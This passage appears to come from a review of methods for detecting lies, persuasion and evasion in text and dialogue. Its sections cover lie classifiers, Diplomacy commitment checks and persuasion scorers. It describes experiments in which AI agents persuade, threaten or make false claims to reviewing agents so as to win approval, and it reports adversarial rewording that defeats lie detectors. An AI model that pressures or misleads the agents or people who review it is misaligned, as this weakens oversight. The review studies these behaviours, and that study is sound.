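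The trial results show how unstable scores on small datasets can be. Samaradiwakara and colleagues first held back a tenth of the 121 transcripts for testing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 84.6% when given four examples, which matches 11 correct answers out of 13. Three other models scored 14.48%, exactly the score a program would get by giving all 13 transcripts the same label when it was right for only four. The table uses the more reliable figures from a second test, in which each transcript was used for testing once. DistilBERT, the best fine-tuned model in the first test, scored 77.8% in that test and 62.5% in the second.

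GPT-4o's advantage on the trials depended on the examples, since it scored only 53.6% without them. The best result used the examples most similar to the statement being judged. Some of these may have come from the same trial or speaker, which could have made the verdict easier to guess.

Models prompted without examples often give nearly every statement the same label. GPT-4o scored 40.5% on the Italian utterances, close to the roughly 40% that a program would score by calling all of them truthful. Two smaller models scored about 26%, close to the score for calling all of them deceptive. Asking the models to reason before answering helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

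Miah and colleagues found a similar pattern in statements by people who described someone they liked or disliked, half of them dishonestly. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was right 67.9% of the time, while GPT-4o with examples in its prompt was right 55.7% of the time. Fine-tuned large language models were the most accurate in their study, so the weak results above seem to come from prompting rather than the models' size or design.

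GPT-4o is several generations old. *Lie detection and language models*, by the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026), tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same collection of statements. The model was given pairs of statements by one person, one true and one false, and labelled 110 of 159 pairs correctly (69.2%). Choosing between two statements is easier than judging one. If the signs of lying follow bell curves of equal width for lies and truths, 69.2% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single statements. That would be better than GPT-4o but worse than the fine-tuned RoBERTa.

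### Where the statements come from

Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy varied more by data source than by type of classifier. Predicted accuracy was 62.0% for offline experiments, which include laboratory studies and face-to-face interviews, 80.5% for online experiments, and 83.1% for material collected from websites. The offline figure is imprecise, with an interval of 45.4% to 75.6%, but it is the lowest, and offline experiments are closer to real conversation than hotel reviews are.

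One explanation is the amount of training data. The median offline experiment had 277 statements, compared with 1,031 for online experiments and nearly 8,900 for website material. Another is the range of lies studied. Nearly all the online studies without full experimental control dealt with complete fabrications, while the offline experiments also covered concealment and lies embedded in true accounts. Those are harder to detect. The fine-tuned model in *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) was right 64% of the time on accounts that mixed lies with truth.

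### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In practice, a classifier will be applied to statements unlike its training data. Loconte and colleagues estimate that testing on a different dataset lowers accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, from 81.1% to 76.4%. About a quarter of the models in their review had been tested this way.

Some drops in accuracy are much larger than the average. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance, including one where a model that could detect false opinions failed on false statements about people's plans. The average drop is probably small because many researchers chose a second dataset that resembled the first.

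*UNIDECOR* tests this by training a version of RoBERTa on one dataset and applying it to others. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) instead trains on all but one of a group of US datasets and tests on the one left out. The last column of the table shows what a program would score by calling every text deceptive.

| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Classifier | Same label for every text |
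|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago hotel reviews | Boulder reviews of hotels and appliances | F1 | 0.76 | 0.82 or 0.46 |
| Boulder reviews | Chicago hotel reviews | F1 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Other US datasets | Stories from a radio game | Accuracy | 33% | 67% |

The first two scores are less impressive when compared with the last column. They appear to be F1 scores for the deceptive label alone, and a program that flagged every Chicago review as deceptive would get 0.67. For the Boulder reviews, the comparison depends on how many are deceptive, and *UNIDECOR* gives two conflicting counts. If about 70% are deceptive, flagging every review would get 0.82 and beat the classifier. If about 30% are, it would get only 0.46, which would mean the classifier learned something that transfers.

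In the radio game, a panellist tells three stories, only one of which is true. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* attributes the classifier's 33% accuracy to its recognising only the truthful stories. The classifier used only linguistic cues and in effect labelled every story true.

Performance was even worse on the game datasets in *UNIDECOR*. The F1 scores for Diplomacy and Mafiascum were 0, which means the classifier caught no deceptive texts. Lies are rare in Diplomacy, so a classifier can do well in training by never flagging anything. The Mafiascum texts average nearly 4,700 words and punctuation marks, but RoBERTa can process only about 500 at a time.

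Transfer fails partly because the same cue can correlate positively with deception in one dataset and negatively in another. Velutharambath and colleagues measured how strongly various cues correlate with deception in several datasets. The share of words such as "should" and "would" had a correlation of −0.09 with the deception label in one dataset and 0.12 in another, and neither confidence interval included zero. A classifier that learned this cue's weight from the first dataset would give it the wrong sign for the second. The correlations are also weak, and in their earlier German study, Velutharambath and colleagues found no significant correlation between previously reported cues and the labels.

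Changing the language makes classifiers even less reliable. Loconte and colleagues cite evidence that some cues carry over between domains within one language but not between languages. This is hard to study well because 82% of the reports in their review used only English data. A classifier that has performed well in English therefore needs to be tested again before anyone uses it on Italian or German.

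Accuracy also falls when someone rewords a lie to make it seem truthful. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) reports that it dropped to 51% in the worst case tested. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports 46% to 48% accuracy on statements that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, after lies were reworded to seem truthful and truthful statements to seem deceptive.

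### The surrounding conversation

Most of these classifiers classify each statement on its own, even when earlier turns of the dialogue are available. In a 2021 study of Italian court hearings, Tommaso Fornaciari and colleagues found that including nearby text improved classification only if it came from the same speaker, and that including the questions put to that speaker did not help.

This result makes sense because the utterances average only 15 words and punctuation marks, so a witness's previous answer adds a good deal of evidence about how that witness talks. It also fits the interviews studied by Levitan and colleagues, where classifiers did better when given the replies to follow-up questions.

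Surrounding text probably brought only a modest benefit in the court hearings. *When lies are mostly truthful* reports that Fornaciari and colleagues achieved 71.61% accuracy. Samaradiwakara and colleagues later reached a weighted F1 of 71.95% on single utterances from the same collection, with no surrounding text. The measures and test sets differ, so this comparison can rule out only a large benefit.

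### Comparing promises with moves

Facts from outside a conversation can be more useful for detecting deception than additional dialogue. In the game Diplomacy, for example, researchers can compare what players said with the orders they then submitted for their armies and fleets.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes a program that detects broken commitments in the board game Diplomacy. The program first translates a message into a structured description of the proposed moves. If Germany agrees to move a fleet to Sweden, for example, the program records that move as a commitment. It then checks Germany's final orders and reports a broken commitment if the move is missing.

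Detecting persuasion also requires knowing what the player had planned before the conversation, because a transcript alone can't show what they would have done anyway. Human players entered their intended orders before each round of negotiation, and the program could read the AI player Cicero's plans directly. If England suggests the move to Sweden, the program counts Germany as persuaded when the move is in Germany's final orders but was not in its original plan.

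The researchers checked the program on about 4,800 messages.

| What the program looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Broken commitment | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Successful persuasion | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Half of the reported broken commitments were therefore false alarms. Many came from mistakes in translating ordinary English into moves. The program also uses only one previous message as context, so it can misinterpret an agreement reached over a longer exchange, and it can't check a general promise such as an offer of alliance. These errors weaken the finding that humans broke more commitments than Cicero. The rates were only 1.2% to 1.5% of messages for humans and under 0.8% for Cicero, and the program may misinterpret human messages more often.

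Even a real broken commitment may not be a lie, since plans change and players make mistakes when entering orders. Players can also lie without promising a move, for example about a third country's intentions.

Still, the players did much worse at spotting lies. In these games they sent 45 deliberate lies to other humans. The recipients marked 162 messages as lies, but only five of those marks were correct.

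### Offers that are too good to be true

The comparison with final orders works only after the moves are public, when it is too late for the victim. *Should I Trust You?* presents a method that tries to give a warning beforehand. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is for each player, and calculates three values for a proposal:

- *Bait* is how much the recipient would gain by accepting if the proposer kept the promise.
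- *Switch* is how much the recipient would lose if they accepted and the proposer broke the promise.
- *Edge* is how much the proposer would gain from the recipient's acceptance while breaking the promise.

In one example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia but plans to attack Trieste. Italy would gain 0.054 by helping an honest Austria instead of attacking Vienna, so the offer is attractive. If Italy helps and Austria attacks Trieste, Italy is 0.102 worse off than if Austria had kept its word. Austria gains 0.011 from Italy's help. A classifier receives these three numbers and BERT's representation of the message, and returns a probability that the proposal is deceptive.

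The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from the 2020 games, of which the senders had marked 80 as lies.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated move values and text | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Neural network from the 2020 study, with earlier messages and the players' relative strength | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Human recipients in the 2020 study | 0.252 | 0.203 |

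The new method flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Because it flagged so few, a rough 95% interval for its precision runs from 76% to 99%. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that it could evaluate, and the program had mistranslated the other 20. When people corrected the translations by hand, recall rose to 0.300. On messages that explicitly proposed moves, recall was 0.413 and precision was 0.868.

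Llama, a small model from Meta, also had information beyond the messages, since its prompt described the board and gave Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. But it tended to treat any difference between the prediction and the message as a lie, and a player may have several reasonable moves. It flagged 45.5% of all messages as lies, and its precision of 0.095 was barely above the 0.08 that random flagging would give.

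These results are good evidence that the whole system works better than the alternatives, but they don't show how much the move values contribute, because the main comparison doesn't include the same classifier using only the text.

In a much larger collection of online games without lie labels, the method flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers who could see the final orders judged 72.7% of the flags correct. The method would be difficult to use on a car sale, where nobody has a program to calculate what each side stands to gain. It is more promising for negotiations with limited options and known payoffs.

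### The claimed ceiling of 70% to 75%

Loconte and colleagues argue that verbal lie detection has reached a ceiling. Their average accuracy of 74.4% is close to the results of different methods. The manual scoring methods mentioned earlier reach about 70%, and interviewing techniques that make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. An earlier analysis estimated that a good combination of known cues could reach 67.86%. If such different methods all level off at about the same accuracy, the limit may come from the statements themselves, because some lies are worded just like truths.

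Newer work partly supports this. Kleinberg and colleagues fine-tuned the language model FLAN-T5 on about 4,500 true and invented personal stories, and it was right about 80% of the time. Pfründer and colleagues got 78% on the same stories with ModernBERT, a more recent model. Both results are somewhat above the supposed ceiling, but the newer model did no better.

However, 74.4% is an average rather than an upper limit, and results vary widely, with many above it. Some of the higher results reflect flawed datasets, as with the hotel reviews, but that has to be shown case by case. Loconte and colleagues also point out that researchers often tested the manual methods on the same statements they had used to develop them, which makes the agreement at 70% less impressive. Even a real limit would apply only to a particular kind of evidence, and a classifier given more information about the speaker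 may be able to exceed it.

Philosophy bear's experiment tests that last possibility. It uses transcripts from 80 people, each of whom made one true and one false claim to like someone, and one true and one false claim to dislike someone. Human judges who watched the videos were right 51.8% of the time. The blogger ran the transcripts through Ministral-3-8B, a small language model, and trained logistic regressions on its internal activations, without asking the model any questions about lying.

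| Information available | Correct | Accuracy | Rough equivalent on single statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement, known to be positive or negative | 238 of 318 | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Two statements of the same kind by one person, exactly one of them false | 139 of 159 pairs | 87.4% | 79% |
| The same, plus that person's other two statements with their labels | 149 of 158 pairs | 94.3% | 87% |

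The first result is almost exactly the average Loconte and colleagues found. The other two come from an easier task, in which one statement in each pair is false and the classifier only has to choose which. The last column converts these two results to the accuracy expected on single statements, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

Under the same assumption, a classifier that is right 74.8% of the time on single statements would be right about 83% of the time on pairs, even if the two statements came from different people. So roughly 8 of the 12.6 points between the first two rows probably come from judging pairs instead of single statements. The rest comes from comparing a person with themselves, which removes differences in how people normally talk.

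An investigator could sometimes obtain such information. Philosophy bear notes that a suspect may have made earlier statements known to be true or false, and an interviewer could ask for more. But the investigator would seldom know that exactly one of two new statements was a lie. The blogger also calls the 94.3% figure provisional, because information about the test statements may have leaked into the training.

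The classifier may not be detecting lies in general, either. Philosophy bear found that the pattern separating lies from truths in positive statements was unrelated, or even slightly opposite, to the pattern in negative statements. The classifier is probably picking up how the speaker really feels. Someone who falsely claims to like a colleague still dislikes them, and their choice of words may reveal some of that dislike. The seller's lie about the gearbox need not conceal any feeling about the car, so such a classifier might have nothing to detect.

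## Detecting persuasion

"Persuasion detection" can mean three different tasks: detecting an attempt to persuade, identifying the technique, or trying to establish whether the speaker changed the listener's mind. In a conversation about giving to charity, the tasks would be flagging a plea for money, labelling it as an appeal to guilt, and working out whether the plea caused the donation.

A transcript contains most of the evidence that a speaker tried to persuade someone, although researchers have to decide how much advocacy counts as an attempt. It also contains the words that make up a persuasion technique, but techniques overlap, so the right label depends partly on the annotation scheme. The transcript can't show whether the persuasion worked.

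### Spotting an attempt

An attempt to persuade is easiest to detect when it has a concrete sign, such as a product recommendation. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, used a language model to generate 630 conversations between a chatbot and a user. In a third of them the user asks for a recommendation, in another third the chatbot recommends a product unasked, and in the rest it recommends nothing. Guessing would classify 33% of the conversations correctly. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, classified 65.4% correctly when its prompt contained only definitions, and 86.4% when it also contained one example of each group. A network small enough to run on the user's device classified 78.6% correctly.

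The transcript alone shows whether the user asked for a recommendation. The conversations were also unusually clear, because two annotators checked them all and the team corrected or regenerated any that did not match the intended group. A company that wanted to hide a sales pitch would presumably make it less obvious.

When there is no product to look for, a detector's result depends heavily on how persuasion is defined. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five AI models on everyday subjects such as mental health and politics. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the AI turns using a list of 40 persuasion techniques. It labeled at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns, including turns by models that had not been told to persuade. Of 372 Reddit comments that people wrote about the same questions, 63.4% contained a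 technique.

The most common label was "Logical Appeal", which Gemini gave to 68.9% of the AI turns. If giving a reason counts as persuasion, almost any useful advice will be flagged. A detector that flags 99.96% of turns can't single out those in which a model is pushing the user towards something. The comparison with Reddit may also partly reflect reply length, since longer replies have more room for persuasion techniques.

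Two experts labelled 53 of the AI responses. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, averaged 0.597 across the separate techniques and was 0.847 when all the yes-or-no decisions were pooled. The pooled figure also reflects agreement about which techniques are common and which are rare, so the average is the better guide for someone interested in a particular technique.

### Labelling one turn

Much of the work on identifying persuasion techniques in dialogue goes back to *Persuasion for Good*, a 2019 collection in which one online worker tries to persuade another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. Wang and colleagues created the collection and labelled about 300 of its 1,017 dialogues with ten strategies, including logical, emotional and credibility appeals.

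In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) relabelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns with a finer scheme of 41 strategies in 11 categories, plus nine labels for ordinary conversation, such as greetings. In one turn, the persuader says that hunger kills children every minute, then asks, "Don't you want to help stop that?"

To label a turn, a language model receives the turn's text, up to five earlier turns and the definitions of all the labels. It first chooses a category, such as "Norms / Morality / Values", and then a strategy within that category, such as "Guilt Induction". If it chooses the wrong category, it can't choose the right strategy.

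The example also shows why labellers disagree. The first sentence alone could pass as an emotional appeal, while the question makes the listener seem wrong to refuse. The model has to give the whole turn one label. The closest label in the ten-strategy scheme is probably emotional appeal, so two labellers could describe the same turn in different terms and both be correct.

Because the schemes differ, Petrova and colleagues could compare their labels with the 2019 human labels only after reducing both to three broad groups: persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else. On 3,047 turns, labels from their main model, Qwen3 30B, agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.507. The 2019 labellers had agreed with each other at above 0.70 on a similar measure, using the ten strategies. Some of the disagreement may come from translating between the schemes, but three groups should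 be much easier to tell apart than 41 strategies.

### Confirming a label and choosing one

A second check gave a better result: an expert reviewed 100 of the model's labels and confirmed 84, with a rough 95% interval of 76% to 90%. The sample covered every strategy the model had used, so rare strategies probably make up a larger share of the sample than of the dialogues.

The expert saw the model's label before judging it, which makes the test easier to pass. Most of the 16 rejected labels involved similar strategies, such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal. When a turn fits both, a reviewer can reasonably accept whichever label they are shown, even if they would have chosen the other themselves.

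Suppose that 24 of the 84 confirmed labels had one equally good alternative. An expert labelling the turns without seeing the model's labels would choose the alternative for about 12 of them, and agreement with the same labels would fall from 84% to 72%. Seeing a label may also influence the reviewer, which would widen the gap between the two figures. Petrova and colleagues therefore report the 84% as verification and do not calculate a kappa from it.

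Confirmation tests also fail to measure recall when a detector can apply several labels or none. Reviewers see only the labels the detector applied, not the ones it missed, so the share they confirm estimates precision.

### Fewer labels, higher scores

Merging similar labels raises agreement even without relabeling. Petrova and colleagues had two more models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi-4, label the same turns, then compared the labels from each pair of the three models at three levels of detail.

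| Level of detail | Kappa between pairs of models | All three models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Individual strategies | 0.38–0.54 | 34.1% of turns |
| Categories of strategies | 0.44–0.62 | 47.5% of turns |
| Persuasion or ordinary conversation | 0.66–0.75 | – |

When one model labels a turn as a moral appeal and another labels it as guilt induction, they disagree in the first row but agree in the second, which merges the two strategies because both concern moral obligation. This raises agreement, but the merged label no longer shows whether the speaker used guilt.

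Dropping a label can have a similar effect. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.77 on each of four techniques and 0 on a fifth. Its macro-F1 is 0.62. If the researchers drop the fifth technique, the macro-F1 rises to 0.77, even though the detector classifies no sentence better than before.

The higher score fairly describes performance on the remaining techniques, but the detector still misses the fifth, which some users may need to find.

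Researchers may also simplify a scheme before they apply it widely. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) began with 50 candidate strategies and ended with 14 categories for whole conversations. Two trained raters coded a validation set of 141 conversations, and the team dropped three strategies that the raters never marked. This is sensible, but agreement on 14 categories is weak evidence of how well raters could have told the original 50 apart.

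Detection performance also depends on the unit of text. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained detectors for propaganda techniques in news articles. F1 was 0.30 for finding the exact phrase and 0.82 for classifying whether a sentence contained the technique.

### Techniques in news articles

Jose and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to build six detectors, one for each of six techniques. To test the detectors on new material, the team had three experts mark the techniques in 200 articles written by Meta's Llama 3.1. The experts could not see the detectors' output.

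| Technique | Kappa between two experts | Kappa between detector and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Name-calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

The detector agreed with the experts on loaded language (words with strong emotional force) about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On appeal to fear, the experts agreed closely with each other, but the detector agreed with them less. It had trouble telling frightening rhetoric from factual reports of danger, and flagged a sentence about people wondering when the next major earthquake would strike as an appeal to fear.

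Even the experts had limited agreement on the label "doubt", which means questioning someone's credibility. Better training might not help much until people agree on what the label covers. The detector also relied on a crude cue, mainly flagging sentences phrased as questions. Jose and colleagues left doubt out of their later analysis.

These kappas measure agreement on how many times a technique appears in an article, with counts of four or more grouped together. If the detector and an expert each find three appeals to fear in an article, they count as agreeing perfectly, even if they found them in entirely different sentences. The table is therefore good evidence that the detector can compare how often articles use a technique, but weaker evidence that a particular sentence it highlights contains that technique.

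The same study found much better agreement between the detector and the experts on whether an article was propaganda at all, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.97. But Llama had written the articles from two contrasting prompts, one asking for an extreme, one-sided piece and the other for neutral reporting. Ordinary opinion writing would probably be harder to classify.

Results are much worse with a longer list of techniques and several languages. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists that highlights 23 techniques in articles and posts. Its classifier, which dates from 2023–24, has a macro-F1 of 23.7% across nine languages. Its micro-F1, which gives common techniques more weight, is 41.8%. The gap suggests that the classifier does particularly badly on rare techniques.

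### Techniques in debates and conversations

Parliamentary debates are closer to conversation, since speakers answer one another. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, labelled 25 techniques in Bulgarian and Polish debates and in Russian Telegram posts. They fine-tuned a language model for each language and tested it on single sentences. The table gives F1 for six of the techniques and the average for all 25.

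| Technique | Bulgarian debates | Polish debates | Russian posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Doubt | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Loaded language | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Straw man | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Whataboutism | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 25 techniques | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Loaded language and name-calling often depend on a few recognisable words, but identifying whataboutism, which answers a criticism by pointing to someone else's fault, requires knowing what came before. "And what did your government do about the hospitals?" may be a fair question in a debate about hospitals and a diversion in a debate about corruption. A straw man misstates an opponent's position, so a reader has to know what the opponent said. Piskorski and colleagues report that their annotators also found whataboutism and straw men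 especially hard to recognise.

The zeros are limited evidence because the Polish test set contains only three sentences with whataboutism and the Russian one five, and the Russian model had far less training data. Prompted models also performed poorly. Five of them, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved macro-F1 scores between 0.20 and 0.29 when asked to find six broad strategies without examples. Newer models might do better, especially if the prompt included the earlier speeches.

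Scores are higher in some dialogue-like settings, but the tests differ. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), GPT-5 mini labelled AI agents' social media posts with six principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as authority and scarcity. Human evaluators judged its labels correct 87.3% of the time. Comparing that figure and the 84% for the charity dialogues with an F1 of 0.24 does not show that persuasion is easier to detect in dialogue than in debate, because the labelling schemes differ and judging a label correct is an easier standard than matching labels that people chose independently.

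### How people judged an automatic scorer

Smith and colleagues ran experiments in which AI agents tried to influence each other, and used Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, to score the transcripts. The model answered yes-or-no questions about each transcript, then quoted passages and labelled them. Its eight persuasion labels were Cialdini's six principles, "Manipulation", and "Social Engineering", which covers appeals to group identity and peer pressure. To test the scoring, reviewers answered questions without seeing the model's answers, and checked its labels with the labels visible.

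The team recruited 247 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, to rate 300 transcripts. Two people rated 53 of the transcripts, for 353 ratings in all. In the first part, an annotator read the conversation and answered up to four of the questions the scorer had answered, without seeing the scorer's answers. In the second part, the annotator saw each quoted passage with the scorer's label and its definition, and said whether the label was correct.

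| What people judged | Agreement with scorer | Kappa with scorer | Agreement between two people | Kappa between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind questions, all four** | 75% | 0.45 | 68% | 0.27 |
| Did the agent attempt persuasion? | 75% | 0.47 | 58% | 0.17 |
| Did it express a threat? | 82% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.39 |
| Did it refuse an instruction? | 70% | 0.24 | 66% | 0.08 |
| Did it change its proposal? | 73% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.09 |
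| **Shown labels, all kinds** | 81% | – | 76% | 0.14 |
| Persuasion technique | 76% | – | 75% | 0.19 |
| Coercion technique | 83% | – | 77% | 0.29 |
| False claim | 85% | – | 77% | 0.01 |
| Agent's own report of a falsehood | 89% | – | 81% | −0.04 |

People judged 76% of the scorer's 1,350 persuasion labels correct. The kappa of 0.19 in the same row measures how far two people agreed with each other about whether the labels were correct, on the 208 labels both had seen. It does not measure their agreement with the scorer.

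The two people gave the same answer 75% of the time. Kappa is low because both accepted most labels, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each had accepted 81% of the labels at random, they would have agreed 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²). With that rate of chance agreement, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) = 0.19. They agreed little about which labels were wrong.

A kappa between the annotators and the scorer would be meaningless in this part, because every label the scorer shows counts as an answer of "correct". The agreement expected by chance therefore equals the actual agreement, however good or bad the labels are.

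The blind questions are a better test of whether the scorer can detect an attempt to persuade. The scorer's kappa with the annotators was 0.47, while the kappa between two annotators was only 0.17. This can happen if individual annotators make different mistakes and the scorer is closer to what most of them would say. Two annotators who each independently disagreed with the scorer in a quarter of cases would agree with each other 62.5% of the time. The actual agreement between annotators was close to that, at 58%, although this figure comes from only 53 transcripts.

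Smith and colleagues also report that when two people agreed about a label they were shown, they sided with the scorer 94% of the time. Chance alone could produce this figure, because two people who each accepted 81% of labels at random would side with the scorer in about 95% of the cases where they agreed. The corresponding figure for the blind questions, 84%, is more informative because people had not seen the scorer's answers.

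To find out why people and the scorer differed, the team read 48 disagreements, giving priority to those where both annotators had rejected the scorer's answer. The scorer was clearly wrong in twelve. In six, it had labelled a remark such as "I will not revise it" as a refusal to follow instructions, and in the other six it had labelled threats or punishments as persuasion.

Nearly all the others came from ambiguous instructions. The scorer's prompt defined each technique and gave examples, some of which were broader than the definitions. The scorer tended to follow the examples, while people, who saw both, tended to follow the definitions. For instance, "commitment" means getting someone to agree to something small and then presenting the real request as the same kind of step. The scorer also applied it to statements such as "you already classified ...", which only remind the other agent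 of an earlier decision.

Narrower examples would probably make the scorer agree with the annotators more often, at least on these labels. But whether the existing labels are wrong depends on whether the examples or the definitions match what the researchers meant. For the same reason, error rates from one study are hard to apply to another, even when both use a label called "Commitment".

In a separate audit of 104 transcripts, 23% of the scorer's false-claim labels were wrong. The team then removed 5,843 of the 91,114 labels to eliminate five common kinds of error. If the audited transcripts were typical, about 18% of the remaining labels would still be wrong, close to the 15% that annotators rejected.

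### Manipulation labels

People rejected about a third of the passages labelled "manipulation", and similar shares for social engineering and commitment, compared with about a fifth for the other five persuasion techniques. Manipulation was defined as exploiting biases, such as reluctance to abandon something one has already paid for, to undermine the other side's ability to decide. But the scorer also used the label when an agent merely reframed a finding. For example, an agent that calls a security flaw "minor" may be manipulating the reviewer or simply arguing that the flaw is minor.

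Other detectors define manipulation differently. Piskorski and colleagues' category "Manipulative Wording" covers loaded language, exaggeration, repetition and deliberate vagueness, all of which could appear in an honest but angry speech. Prompted models reached an F1 of 0.33 to 0.50 for this category. These scores measure how well the models find a style of writing, and they provide little evidence about whether the models can recognise someone exploiting a bias.

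MentalManip is a 2024 dataset on manipulation in conversation. Deol and colleagues point out that most such work deals with manipulation in general or in social situations, and they built their chatbot conversations because hidden product recommendations had received little attention. A detector trained on MentalManip would therefore need a separate test before anyone relied on it to find covert sales pitches. Deol and colleagues' labels record whether the user asked for a recommendation, which is easier to verify than manipulation but differs from it, because a chatbot can recommend a useful product unasked or use unfair pressure after the user has asked for advice.

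### Whether the listener changed their mind

The charity dialogues include a record of who donated, so researchers can compare persuasion techniques with outcomes. In dialogues that Qwen labeled as containing guilt induction, 32.7% of listeners donated, compared with 56.0% in the others. The gap was about the same with labels from the other two models, although only 16 dialogues received the guilt label from all three.

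Persuaders may turn to guilt after the listener has already shown reluctance, as Petrova and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't conclude that guilt backfires. Persuaders may use reciprocity after the listener has agreed to give, which could explain why 72.2% of listeners donated in dialogues with that strategy. In the example given for reciprocity, the persuader says, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself," apparently after the listener had already agreed to give.

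Techniques also predict donations poorly. A model given only the categories of strategy that appeared in a dialogue had an AUROC of 0.58, barely above chance. A simpler model, whose inputs were guilt, reciprocity and the listener's expressed mood and interest, reached 0.67. The listener's replies are probably better evidence than the persuader's wording, but a willing donor may sound interested from the start, whatever the persuader says.

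Which techniques predict success also depends on the topic. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), evidence and argumentation were linked to success on policy topics, while sentiment was a stronger predictor on interpersonal ones. A detector that combined techniques into a single persuasiveness score would need different weights for each type of topic.

Asking readers how persuasive a conversation seems is not a reliable way to measure persuasion. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had seven people compare each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts from political debates and choose the more persuasive speaker. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.188. When the votes were pooled, all nine AI debaters ranked above all 13 human ones, so readers shared some preferences. But they were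 judging arguments made to someone else, and the study didn't measure whether their own views changed.

Some researchers use a language model as the listener and record whether it gives in. The result depends on how they build the listener. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), the same persuasion method succeeded 37.4% of the time on a benchmark whose simulated listeners draw on past experiences, and 89% to 100% on three other benchmarks.

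Comparing against conversations in which nobody tries to persuade gives better evidence, as in the Diplomacy study that compared players' orders with their earlier plans. When Smith and colleagues instructed one agent to persuade another that had to approve its request, approvals rose by about 19 percentage points across three kinds of review. This increase doesn't measure the effect of the arguments alone, because the persuading agent also had more chances to win approval. Conversations with the instruction continued after a rejection, while those without it ended at the first decision.

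## Detecting evasive answers

Evasion is easier than deception to judge from a transcript, because the question and the reply are both in the text. Open refusals are easy to recognise, but the text rarely shows whether the speaker had a good reason to refuse. Replies that give only part of an answer, or imply one without stating it, are harder to classify.

Researchers published two large tests of evasion detectors in early 2026. SemEval-2026 Task 6, also called CLARITY, uses interviews with US presidents, and EvasionBench uses earnings calls, in which company executives answer analysts' questions.

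### Three levels and nine types

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes the CLARITY scheme, which sorts replies into three levels by how many interpretations they allow. A clear reply allows one, an ambivalent reply allows several, and a clear non-reply openly withholds the information. Each level contains one or more of nine reply types.

Suppose the car in the earlier example has had its gearbox and brakes replaced, and the buyer asks what repairs it has had. The table gives an invented reply for each type. The definitions are condensed from the competition's list in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026).

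| Level | Type | What the speaker does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the information in the expected form | "A new gearbox and new brakes." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives the information without stating it outright | "The gearbox and brakes are a lot younger than the car." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only part of the information | "New brakes, among other things." |
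| Ambivalent | General | Stays on the topic but leaves out the specifics | "Just what you'd expect at its age." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on the topic, then makes a different point | "Repairs matter, but look how low the mileage is." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | "You won't find this colour anywhere else." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses to answer | "I'd rather not go into that." |
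| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says that they don't know | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | "Do you mean since I've owned it?" |

The reply is recognisable as partial only because the seller adds "among other things". If he said just "New brakes", the reply would look explicit, and nothing in the text would reveal the missing gearbox.

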